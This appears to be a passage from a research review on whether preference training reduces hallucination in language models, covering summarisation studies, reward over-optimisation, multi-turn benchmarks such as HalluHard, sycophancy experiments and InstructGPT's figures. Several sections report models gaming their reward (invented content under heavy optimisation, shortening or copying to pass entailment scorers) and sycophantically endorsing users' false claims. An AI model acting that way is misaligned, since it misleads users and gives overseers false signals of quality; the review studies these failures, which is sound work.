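Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. Accuracy meant faithfulness to the post, and a summary with any unsupported statement could score at most 5. The PPO models beat the SFT models on all four ratings, with the largest gain in coverage.

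A summary can get a high accuracy rating while containing very little information. One poster had forgotten to give her boss her schedule, so she had no shifts that week. The pretrained model's summary, "I royally screwed up and I don't know what to do", scored 7 for accuracy and 3 for coverage. The SFT model's summary falsely stated that the poster had been scheduled for the wrong week, and it scored 5 for accuracy. The larger PPO model's summary was factually correct and scored 7 for accuracy and 6 for coverage.

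The PPO models wrote more than the SFT models, so saying less can't explain their higher accuracy ratings. More copying doesn't explain the larger model's gain either. Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of a summary's two-word sequences that also appear in the post in the same order. After PPO, this share fell from 48.9% to 46.0% for the larger model but rose from 49.0% to 53.3% for the smaller one.

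Results from automatic scorers are less favourable. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, ran an entailment classifier on summaries that OpenAI had released from its larger PPO model. It classified 94.6% of the Reddit summaries as supported by the post, against 94.1% for an SFT model that Roit and colleagues had trained. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 91.5% for the PPO model and 92.5% for the SFT model. The PPO summaries of Reddit posts were 34% longer, so they contained more material without failing the test more often. But the two models had different starting points, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

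Choi and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They took an SFT version, trained it further with DPO on OpenAI's human comparisons, and also tested a public PPO version trained on the same data. When the models took the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding), AlignScore was 83.5 for the SFT model, 82.6 after DPO and 75.9 after PPO. The FactCC scores were 53.5, 54.1 and 47.5 respectively. DPO on general preference pairs made almost no difference to faithfulness, and PPO appears to have reduced it.

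The disagreement with OpenAI's human ratings may come partly from the automatic scorers. According to *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026), FactCC can't distinguish a mild paraphrase from a complete fabrication. A model that paraphrases more could therefore score lower without making more mistakes. Choi and colleagues favour another explanation, citing a 2024 study by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo which found that human preferences often don't reflect factuality and consistency. The public PPO model is also not the one OpenAI's labellers rated, and its training may have gone too far.

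### Too much optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues tested what happens when training goes too far by running PPO against an earlier version of their reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

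The published samples from this experiment come from a model with a KL divergence of about 250 from the SFT model, compared with 14 and 18 for the two final models. If the divergence is spread evenly over a 48-token summary, each chosen token is about 180 times as likely as under the SFT model at a divergence of 250, and about 1.3 times as likely at 14.

At that point the model's summaries followed a template: an accusation that someone is stubbornly putting something off, a complaint about the harm this does and a final plea for help. Six of the eight samples mention a compromise that someone had tried or offered, but none of the posters' own summaries do. The full posts may contain details that those summaries omit, but it is unlikely that six of the eight posters had tried to compromise. Another sample turns a girlfriend who is secretive about her social media into one who snoops through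 other people's things.

Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers only which summaries they preferred, so the experiment does not measure the error rate at each level of optimisation. They note that even these samples convey the rough gist of the posts, but the invented compromises are the sort of content a faithfulness test should catch. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the final 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the original about 97% of the time. It could detect a familiar kind of error but could still give high scores to strange text unlike anything in its training data.

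### When the example summaries are unfaithful

Preference training starts from an SFT model, which may have learned to add unsupported content from its training summaries. The clearest case is XSum, a dataset of about 227,000 BBC articles that uses each article's opening sentence as the summary and the rest as the document. Journalists often put a name, a date or a job title in the opening sentence and don't repeat it, so the summary often contains facts that the document lacks.

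Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had three people check summaries of 500 XSum articles. They found unsupported content in 76.9% of the summaries written by journalists and in 73.1–79.3% of those written by the four models tested, all trained on XSum.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) directly teaches models to add details that the source doesn't support. For example, one article reports that Zac Goldsmith had become the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The journalist's sentence, which serves as the reference summary, gives the year as 2016, but the rest of the article doesn't mention it. When a model trains on examples like this, it lowers its loss by making the unsupported year more probable. At test time, one fine-tuned model included the correct year in its summary of this article, but it also named the candidate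 "Zac Goldwin" and wrote that he was seeking to stand for Labour.

The journalists knew the story, so their additions were presumably true. More than 90% of the models' additions beyond the article were false. The models had learned to add background without having the journalists' information, much as the biography models in the *FLAME* pilot came to write about facts they hadn't learned.

Faulty examples don't explain every error. The models also contradicted or distorted the article in 16.9–19.9% of their summaries, while the journalists did so in only 7.4% of theirs. Maynez and colleagues attribute these errors to poor understanding of the article.

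Other datasets have the same problem to some degree. Reddit authors know more about their lives than they put in their posts. One wrote in his summary that the feelings between him and a girl were "obviously mutual", and OpenAI's labellers gave the summary 4 out of 7 for accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues also looked at 20 news articles for which their labellers strongly preferred the article's first three sentences to the official summary. Ten of the summaries contained information that wasn't in the article.

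One remedy is to remove the faulty examples before SFT. Roit and colleagues did this with their entailment classifier, which kept 60% of XSum's training summaries. After this filtering, the share of the model's summaries that human raters judged fully supported rose only from 27.3% to 31.3%, a difference within the margin of error. The filter was probably too lenient, since the same raters judged only 23.6% of XSum's journalist-written summaries fully supported, so many of the examples it kept must still have been faulty.

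### Rewarding supported summaries

Roit and colleagues got much better results by using the classifier as a reward. Their method isn't preference training in the strict sense, because nobody compares two summaries, but it shows what the same kind of optimisation can do when the reward measures faithfulness. The model writes a summary $y$ of document $x$, and the classifier gives the probability $e(x,y)$ that the document entails it. The total reward is

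$$r(x,y)=(1-\alpha)\log e(x,y)-\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The second term is the usual KL penalty, with the SFT model as the reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\alpha$ as its weight. Dividing the objective by $1-\alpha$ gives the PPO objective with $\beta=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, so $\alpha=0.1$ corresponds to $\beta=0.11$ and $\alpha=0.2$ to $\beta=0.25$. Because of the logarithm, the model gains most by fixing summaries with very low classifier scores. Raising $e$ from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 1.6 to $\log e$, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.1.

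The table gives results on XSum for T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters. The classifier's column covers the whole test set, and the human column covers 100 articles. Three people rated each summary in the human column and answered "no" if they found even a slight unsupported detail. The last column is the share of a summary's words that also occur in the article.

| Training | Classifier: supported | People: supported | Length in tokens | Words found in the article |
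|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.9% | 27.3% | 21.7 | 68.9% |
| SFT on filtered examples | 74.5% | 31.3% | 20.7 | 69.2% |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha=0.2$ | 83.2% | 39.0% | 20.1 | 72.1% |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha=0.1$ | 94.7% | 56.6% | 17.7 | 75.0% |

The classifier gave far higher scores than the human raters did, but the human ratings also improved. For the version with the weaker KL penalty, the classifier's scores rose by 31 points and the raters' by 29. Scores also rose from 41.1 to 54.8 on a separate metric that was not used in training and that checks a summary using questions about its content.

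On this dataset, the more faithful summaries were also better in other ways. The raters thought that more of them covered the important points (78.0%, up from 61.6%) and that more were concise (61.0%, up from 35.0%).

Training did not remove the errors that the classifier missed. By majority vote, the raters found unsupported content in 39 of the 100 summaries from the best version. Of these, 28 added a detail such as a name, number, place or job title. One article mentioned a man called Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. Most of these summaries had passed the classifier. Roit and colleagues suspect that it relied on its own knowledge of the world instead of the article.

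On Reddit posts, the same reward raised the share of summaries that the classifier accepted from 94.1% to 99.4%. OpenAI's PPO model, trained on human comparisons of such summaries, scored 94.6%. Rewarding faithfulness therefore improved it more than training on general preferences did, although the same classifier supplied the reward and measured the result.

### Preferring the model's safest summary

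Choi and colleagues aimed preference pairs at faithfulness without human labels or an outside scorer. They call their method model-based preference optimisation (MPO), and it works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model on example summaries.
2. Have it summarise each new document with beam search, which looks for a highly probable summary. This becomes the preferred answer.
3. Have it summarise the same document by random sampling. This becomes the rejected answer.
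4. Run DPO on these pairs.

The method relies on earlier findings that beam search gives more faithful summaries than sampling. Nobody checks whether this holds for a particular pair, but for GPT-J on Reddit posts, the preferred summaries averaged an AlignScore of 89.2 and the rejected ones 24.7. Choi and colleagues sampled these rejected summaries at a temperature of 5, so they have little to do with the posts. At that temperature, a token that was 1,000 times as likely as another becomes only about four times as likely.

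The paper's largest reported gains over SFT are for GPT-J on Reddit posts. With greedy decoding, MPO scores 3.28 points higher on AlignScore and 5.91 higher on FactCC. With beam search, the gains are 2.40 and 7.92. The greedy comparison is probably fairer, because both models responded to more than 99% of posts. With beam search, the SFT model responded to 81.2% and the MPO model to 99.9%, so the two averages may cover different posts.

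The size of the gain varied widely between models, as this table of AlignScores before and after MPO shows.

| Model and documents | Beam search | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, Reddit | 89.2 → 91.6 | 83.5 → 86.8 |
| Mistral-7B, Reddit | 87.9 → 92.1 | 82.7 → 89.4 |
| Llama-2 7B, Reddit | 84.9 → 85.3 | 77.7 → 78.0 |
| GPT-J, XSum | 64.0 → 65.3 | 52.7 → 54.4 |
| Mistral-7B, XSum | 66.3 → 68.6 | 60.0 → 64.6 |
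| Llama-2 7B, XSum | 65.8 → 67.3 | 57.6 → 60.5 |

Mistral improved by more than the headline figure, while Llama-2 hardly improved on Reddit posts. More SFT on human-written examples helped Llama-2 more on those posts than preference training did, raising its beam-search score to 87.9, but it lowered the beam-search scores of GPT-J and Mistral on both datasets.

The method also depends heavily on how the pairs are made. When Choi and colleagues used greedy summaries as the rejected answers, GPT-J's AlignScore fell sharply to 52.0 and its summaries shared almost no words with the human-written ones. They think the model was confused because the greedy and beam-search summaries were very similar. The DPO loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two answers, so a model can reduce it by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls further. When two answers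 share most of their wording, making one less likely tends to make the other less likely too.

Reversing the labels, so that the random summaries were the preferred answers, lowered AlignScore by a surprisingly small 1.6 points from the SFT model's score. Beam search may have hidden much of the damage, because it discards improbable text even after training has made it somewhat more likely.

MPO's summaries were not clearly better overall than those from DPO trained on human preferences. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, rated MPO's summaries better 50.3% of the time with greedy decoding and 47.3% with beam search. Choi and colleagues suggest that MPO may be weaker on qualities such as fluency. The DPO model also had an advantage in training data, with several pairs per post to MPO's one.

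The researchers then asked people to judge 100 pairs of summaries. In half of the pairs, only MPO's summary had an AlignScore above 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and in the other half, only DPO's did. People chose the summary with the higher score in 69 pairs, so AlignScore reflects human judgement to some extent. They chose MPO's summary in 51 pairs, but this is weak evidence about which model is better in general, because the researchers had selected equal numbers of posts on which each model scored higher.

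### Shorter summaries and copied text

A summariser can become more faithful by leaving out doubtful details or copying sentences from the document, without understanding the document any better. Maynez and colleagues warn that copying is an easy way to game an entailment score.

Part of the gain from the entailment reward comes from leaving details out. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as the offence for which the police had arrested someone. In 13, it had replaced a detail with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. It had changed the main claim in 16 and swapped one detail for another in 8. Some summaries changed in more than one way.

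The best version's summaries were 18% shorter than the SFT model's, but a rough calculation suggests that length alone can't explain the improvement. If errors were spread evenly through the text, cutting the SFT model's summaries by 18% at random would raise the share without errors from 27% to about 35%, well short of the 57% that the raters found. The model instead learned to leave out the kinds of detail that the classifier tended to reject, which improves the summaries if readers can do without those details. The raters' higher marks for covering the important points suggest that readers didn't need them.

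The smallest model in the study, with 220 million parameters, used the shortcut much more, and its summaries shrank to about half the length of the journalists' sentences.

Copying contributed little to the gain on XSum. The share of summary words found in the article rose by 6 points, but Roit and colleagues' measure of the average length of copied stretches rose only from 0.79 to 0.98. The 6-point rise may itself reflect better faithfulness, since summaries with fewer invented names and numbers would also share more words with the article.

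MPO shows a clearer trade-off. Choi and colleagues repeated the procedure for three rounds, each time using the latest model's beam-search summaries as the preferred answers. Faithfulness kept improving, but the model copied more and more from the source. In one example, the third-round summary was nearly the same as the post's title. The SFT model's beam-search summaries already tended to copy, and each round of training strengthened that tendency.

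Changing the decoding method can improve faithfulness as much as preference training does. On XSum, one round of MPO raised the AlignScore of BART, an older summarisation model, from 61.9 to 66.4. Without preference training, BART scored 67.8 when it used a decoding method that looks ahead and favours words likely to lead to a faithful summary. Using those summaries as the preferred answers in MPO raised the score to 68.9, so decoding alone achieved most of the total gain.

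### Newer models and harder sources

These experiments date from 2020 to 2024, and the models that Stiennon, Roit, Choi and their colleagues trained had at most 13 billion parameters. Current rankings of much larger models, such as Vectara's leaderboard, can't show whether the results still hold, because the ranked models differ in their pretraining, SFT examples, preference data and often their reasoning training. A model that ranks well adds little unsupported content, but it could have learned this at any stage of training. A fair test would compare the SFT and preference-trained checkpoints of one model, and would measure length and copying as well as the error rate.

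The sources were also easy to summarise, as they were single news articles or Reddit posts of no more than 512 tokens. The transcript of a medical consultation is harder, because speakers correct themselves and the important facts are scattered. If a doctor proposes one dose of a drug and later settles on a lower one, a clinical note that copies the first dose would be wrong. A scorer that compares each sentence of the note with the most similar part of the transcript could still accept it.

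Omissions also matter more in a clinical note. A news summary loses little if it doesn't say where the astronauts landed, but a note that leaves out an allergy could harm the patient, even if every statement in it is supported. An entailment reward doesn't encourage the model to mention the allergy, so training for clinical notes would also need a reward for covering the facts a doctor has to know.

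## Does preference training reduce hallucination in conversations?

Unlike a summariser, which works from a finished document, a chatbot works from a growing conversation that may already contain false statements by the user or the chatbot itself. Preference training can change how a model handles those errors as well as how often it makes new ones. The best evidence is on agreement with mistaken users, which preference training can increase. Its effect on errors over several turns is harder to establish, because tests such as HalluHard measure only finished models, not the same models before preference training.

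### Contradicting, inventing and going along

Suppose a tenant pastes a lease into a chat and asks how to move out. The lease requires 60 days' notice by letter. If the chatbot replies that 30 days is enough, it has contradicted the source. If it adds from memory that a city law caps cleaning fees at $200, and no such law exists, it has invented a fact. If the tenant then says that an email counts as written notice and the chatbot agrees, it has accepted a falsehood from the conversation. It does the same if it repeats its own 30-day figure two messages later.

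Preference training could reduce one kind of error in a conversation and increase another. A model that learns to stick closely to the text in its context might quote a user's lease more accurately but also repeat its own earlier mistakes more often, because both are in that text. A scorer that accepts earlier turns as support would miss the repeated mistakes.

### Comparing only the last reply

Lambert observes that labellers normally compare only replies to the latest message, so their choices may not penalise an earlier mistake. Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells the tenant in its first reply that the notice period is 30 days, and the tenant later asks it to draft a letter to the landlord. The labeller sees two drafts, both giving 30 days' notice, and picks the more polite one.

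In the reward-model and DPO losses, $x$ is then the whole conversation up to the request, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the two drafts. Because the faulty first reply is part of $x$, its probability doesn't appear in the loss, and this comparison does nothing to make the error less likely. A labeller who didn't reread the lease could even reject a draft that corrected the date, because it would seem to contradict what the assistant had already told the tenant.

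Developers can collect comparisons for first replies too, but the labeller then judges them before any harm has followed. Multi-turn preference optimisation tries to fix this by comparing whole conversations. In the simplest version, the log-ratio for a single answer in the DPO loss becomes a sum over all the model's replies:

$$\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

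Here $a_t$ is the model's reply at turn $t$, $h_t$ is everything before it, and $T$ is the number of turns. If the tenant's conversation is ranked below one that gives the right notice period, training lowers the probability of all the model's replies in it, including the faulty first one.

Because one label now covers several replies, training also makes any good replies in the losing conversation less likely, and it takes more comparisons to work out which reply was at fault. The algebra behind DPO also assumes that the model writes all the text being compared. In a conversation the user writes part of it, so the sum above is an approximation unless the user's messages are fixed or follow predictably from the replies.

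### Replies based on supplied evidence

When a chatbot has a passage to work from, developers can train it on replies that the passage supports. Dziri and colleagues did this with the corrected conversations in *FaithDial*. The most faithful model they tested used an extra contrastive objective, which trains a model by comparing good examples with bad ones. It was also the best at rewording the passage instead of copying it. The benefits of training on *FaithDial* extended to two other dialogue datasets without further training. People also found replies from models trained on *FaithDial* more engaging, more cooperative and easier to interpret.

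Like DPO, a contrastive objective uses bad examples as well as good ones, but this was not preference training, so the result can't show what preference training would add. Running DPO on the corrected and original replies would carry less risk of rewarding facts the model doesn't know than the biography experiments did, because the passage provides the facts. But in the summarisation experiments, DPO badly damaged a summariser when the two answers in each pair were very similar, and a correction that changes only a few words would produce such a pair.

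An early system that did combine dialogue, evidence and preference training was DeepMind's Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) explains how it used a search engine:

1. The model reads the conversation and writes a search query.
2. A program sends the query to Google and puts a page title and a fragment of the page into the conversation.
3. The model writes its reply with that fragment in view.
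4. The interface can show the same fragment to a person as the evidence for the reply.

Sparrow's developers had people judge whether replies broke particular rules, as well as choose the better reply. Separate rule judgements record specific faults that labellers might overlook in a well-written reply when giving only an overall preference. Showing labellers the evidence also addresses this weakness, because they can notice when a reply goes beyond it.

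However, the evidence was only a fragment of the page, so a reply could match it and still misrepresent the page, or say something true that the fragment omitted. Fan and colleagues make the same criticism of SAFE, the search-based checker for long answers, because it reads search snippets instead of full pages. Showing evidence for the latest reply also doesn't address an unsupported statement three turns earlier, unless the labeller goes back to check it.

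### How an early error carries over

A simple model shows how much early errors can matter. Suppose a chatbot has a 10% chance of making an error in each turn, regardless of earlier errors. Over three turns, the expected number of faulty turns is 0.30. Now suppose any error raises the chance to 30% for every later turn, because the chatbot builds on what it has already written.

| Turn | Chance of no earlier error | Chance of an error in this turn |
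|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.12 |
| 3 | 81% | 0.81 × 0.10 + 0.19 × 0.30 = 0.138 |

The expected number of faulty turns is now 0.358, about a fifth more than before. In general, if $p$ is the chance of an error when there has been none so far and $q$ is the chance after an error, the chance at turn $t$ is

$$e_t=(1-p)^{t-1}p+\big(1-(1-p)^{t-1}\big)q$$

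As the conversation gets longer, $e_t$ approaches $q$. With the figures above, it reaches 22% by the tenth turn.

Whether a test can detect this depends on what it scores. In both versions of the example, 27% of three-turn conversations contain at least one error, because carry-over adds errors only to conversations that already have one. A test that marks each conversation as clean or faulty would find no difference between the versions, and neither would a test that scores only first replies.

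Preference training could change $p$ and $q$ in opposite directions. Say that it lowers $p$ from 10% to 9% but makes the model more inclined to stand by what it has written, so that $q$ rises from 30% to 60%. First replies get slightly better, while the expected number of faulty turns rises from 0.358 to 0.404. (These figures are invented, and a real error needn't affect all later turns equally.)

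### HalluHard

HalluHard, the multi-turn benchmark from Fan and colleagues, contains 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Each conversation has three turns. The model answers the opening question and then two follow-up questions, which another language model writes one at a time after reading the conversation so far. Every question about law, research or medicine comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

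For those three domains, the scoring works as follows:

1. A language model extracts claims that the answer supports with a citation, and the researchers sample up to five per answer.
2. A judge model searches the web and opens the cited sources, including PDFs.
3. It checks whether each source exists exactly as cited, and whether the source fully supports the claim.
4. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

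For coding, a judge reads the whole answer and marks it as faulty if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. The researchers scored all 200 coding conversations but, to save money, only 100 in each of the other domains, for a total of 500 per model. The table shows the percentage of claims (or of whole answers, for coding) that failed.

| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with web search |
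|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Web search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5, to the lowest of any model tested. But with search, Opus did slightly worse on coding and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law. On research questions, search greatly reduced references that don't exist or don't match the citation, from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims for Opus. Most of the remaining errors were claims that the cited source didn't fully support.

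A rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of what the model wrote was false. A sound legal principle cited with the wrong page number fails, and so does a claim that its source only partly supports, while a false claim with no citation isn't scored. The average also mixes percentages of claims with percentages of whole coding answers. Two people checked whether the sources supported about 120 claims from ten research answers. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the claims, and the judge matched their agreed verdict 88% of the time.

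Error rates rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, and they checked whether incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later. For GPT-5.2 without thinking, 34 of 166 reappeared (20%), compared with 10 of 256 (4%) for Opus 4.5. Repeated references therefore can't explain much of the rise for at least some models, although an early mistake could also lead to new ones.

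The follow-up questions may also have been harder. The model that wrote them was instructed to be specific, and specific questions are more likely to require facts that a chatbot hasn't learned. In coding, by contrast, error rates fell over the conversation, and Fan and colleagues say that tasks there tended to narrow from a broad project to a particular fix. To isolate carry-over, a researcher could correct the errors in the first reply, ask the same follow-up question, and compare the new answer with the original one.

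HalluHard includes a side experiment with 350 short questions. Models often abstained when asked about an artwork or research paper that didn't exist, but tended to guess about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that traces of the real items in the training data are just enough to make models guess. This fits the threshold argument for short answers.

None of these results measures the effect of preference training, since all the models were finished products. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, open reasoning models such as Kimi-K2-thinking, which had an average failure rate of 80.1%, usually do well on benchmarks. The article suggests that their developers optimised them for benchmark scores. HalluHard can't test this because it has no scores for the same models at earlier stages of training. Its scores cover models released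 between August and December 2025, so they aren't current rates.

### Do people prefer replies that agree with them?

HalluHard's simulated users ask questions without insisting on anything false. Real users often insist on false claims, and sycophancy can then cause hallucination, because a model that endorses one presents it as fact.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy across four writing tasks in all five AI assistants they tested. They looked for a cause in existing preference data and found that labellers were more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic reply to a correct one. Optimising replies against a reward model sometimes made them less truthful and more sycophantic.

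These findings show that preference judgements can favour falsehoods, but a good reply should still agree with the user when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore took account of whether the user's claim was sound. A grading model labelled each claim, for instance as valid, invalid, unsupported or contested, then scored each reply from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The grading model matched the majority verdict of human raters on 92% of 299 test cases.

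They applied this to three sets of human preferences: Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own messages; and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Preferred reply less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-and-harmless | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
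| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider the overall preference for agreement weak. It was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, as with valid factual claims. The datasets differed when the user was wrong. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap in favour of agreement was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in the helpful-and-harmless data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The labels therefore partly support the idea that people reward flattery, but how much they do so depends heavily on who is judging and what they are judging.

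A weak preference in the labels can have a large effect in training. In the helpful-and-harmless data, labellers chose the more agreeable of two replies about 59% of the time. A reward model that had learned nothing else about the replies would score the more agreeable one about 0.35 higher. With $\beta=0.1$, the best model under the penalised objective multiplies the odds of that reply by about 35. If a model was equally likely to write either reply before training, it would write the more agreeable one 97% of the time afterwards.

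That calculation overstates the likely effect, because a real reward model also scores accuracy and clarity, and training normally stops well short of the optimum. The apparent preference for agreement may also partly be a preference for something that accompanies it, such as friendliness. The calculation still shows why auditing the labels isn't enough to predict how sycophantic the trained model will be. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these human labels.

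### What training does to agreement

People's liking for flattery can't fully explain sycophancy. Olmo 3 became much more sycophantic between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and DPO, even though no judge had compared the replies in many of its preference pairs.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran a training experiment with a language model as the judge. They started from lists of values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and searched for 20 likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. Claude Opus then wrote a marking guide for each value from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. The guide for social harmony still included an instruction to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they also made an opposing guide that prioritised its conceptual opposite.

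They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO for 1,000 steps under each guide and tested it on about 3,300 messages written to elicit agreement. The model wrongly agreed in 39.9% of cases with the guides that emphasised the values, 36.9% with the opposing guides and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The difference between the paired guides was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew during training, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000.

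GRPO's arithmetic helps explain how a slight bias in a judge can matter. For each prompt, the model writes several replies, and the algorithm converts their scores $r_i$ into

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that group (a tiny constant added to $\sigma$ prevents division by zero). Suppose that three replies score 7 and a slightly more agreeable one scores 8. The agreeable reply gets 1.73 and the others −0.58. If the scores were 2, 2, 2 and 8, the results would be the same. When replies are otherwise equal, the judge's small preference for agreement counts as much as a large one.

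The experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the values because they expected a bias, and 20 values picked at random gave differences in both directions. They trained only one small model. They also compared marking guides with each other, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model agreed with false claims before training. Many of the test messages concern morals or the user's opinion of themselves, and a model that agrees with these when it shouldn't isn't always making a factual error.

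Training models to be warm can also make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite. Developers who want a warm model may therefore need to reward polite disagreement explicitly, so that the model doesn't learn to treat agreement as part of being kind.

### Context and pushback

Information about the user can also change a model's answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 finished models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the same kind of test message. When the profile matched the person in the message, the rate of unwarranted agreement rose by 7.0 points on average. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

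Longer context alone did not raise the rate. After 32,000 tokens of unrelated science, mathematics and coding questions, the rate fell by 1.5 points. After a similar amount of personal conversation, it rose by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the conversation was someone else's. A chatbot may become more likely to endorse a user's mistake as the conversation becomes more personal, even if it has made no errors itself. The researchers wrote the profiles and conversations in advance, so the tests did not include users reacting to the models' replies.

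Each test also scored only one reply, so it can't show whether a model would keep its answer if the user kept objecting. Testing that requires asking a question with a known answer, then objecting several times without giving new evidence. The tester has to count changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, because a model that rarely changes its answers also keeps its wrong ones.

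An invented example shows why testing only the first answer can mislead. Before preference training, a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. Under pressure, it abandons 5 right answers and corrects 10 wrong ones, which leaves it with 65. After training, it gets 70 right at first, but under pressure it abandons 20 and corrects 12, which leaves it with 62. A single-turn test would show a gain of 10 points, even though the model ends the conversation with 3 fewer right answers than before training.

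Neither HalluHard nor the profile experiment includes an SFT checkpoint, so they can't provide this comparison. Researchers could make it with open recipes such as Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, by putting the same opening questions and objections to the checkpoints from before and after DPO and recording the errors in each turn. To find out whether training on labels for whole conversations helps, they would also need a third checkpoint, trained with those labels instead of labels for last replies, but from the same SFT model and on the same conversations as the DPO checkpoint.

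## When the same model is tested on several tasks, do the gains agree?

The gains often don't agree across tasks. InstructGPT is the best-known example, because OpenAI published scores for the pretrained GPT-3, the SFT model and the final model on two kinds of hallucination. Between the SFT model and the final model, scores improved on avoiding common misconceptions but got worse on faithfulness to supplied text. People have drawn opposite conclusions from these scores about whether preference training reduces hallucination.

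### Two scores that moved in opposite directions

OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022 in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which gives scores on TruthfulQA (higher is better) and hallucination rates on closed-domain tasks (lower is better). In a closed-domain task, such as summarising a document or answering a question about it, the output should contain only information from the prompt.

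| Model | TruthfulQA score | Closed-domain hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 22.4% | 41.4% |
| SFT | 20.6% | 7.8% |
| InstructGPT, after preference training | 41.3% | 17.2% |

The SFT model scored about the same as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA but hallucinated about a fifth as often on closed-domain tasks. InstructGPT scored twice as high as the SFT model on TruthfulQA but hallucinated more than twice as often on the closed-domain tasks. It was still better than GPT-3 on both measures.

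Labellers produced the closed-domain rates by marking whether each output contained a hallucination. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. According to Ouyang and colleagues, closed-domain tasks (summarisation, questions about a supplied text and information extraction) made up only 8.7% of the reward model's prompts.

### How firm are the figures?

The InstructGPT paper gives InstructGPT a hallucination rate of 21%, while OpenAI's announcement gives 17.2%. The two agree on 41% for GPT-3. Neither document explains the difference. The InstructGPT figures may belong to different models, since OpenAI trained one version with PPO alone and also trained another, which it called InstructGPT, on pretraining text.

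OpenAI also says that the version it released to customers used a slightly different training method, but this is a less likely explanation because the announcement's toxicity scores match the paper's for the 175-billion-parameter research models to three decimal places. The paper shows the SFT model's hallucination rate only as a bar in a chart, so the exact figure of 7.8% comes from the announcement. InstructGPT's rate is more than double the SFT model's and well below GPT-3's, whichever InstructGPT figure is used.

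The TruthfulQA scores are harder to reconcile. The announcement describes its results as combined across model sizes, but Ouyang and colleagues list scores for each size and prompt, and no obvious combination of them produces all three of the announcement's figures. Its SFT score of 20.6% matches the largest SFT model with one of the prompts. With the same prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored 24.2% and the largest InstructGPT 31.5%. On those figures, preference training raised the SFT score by about half instead of doubling it.

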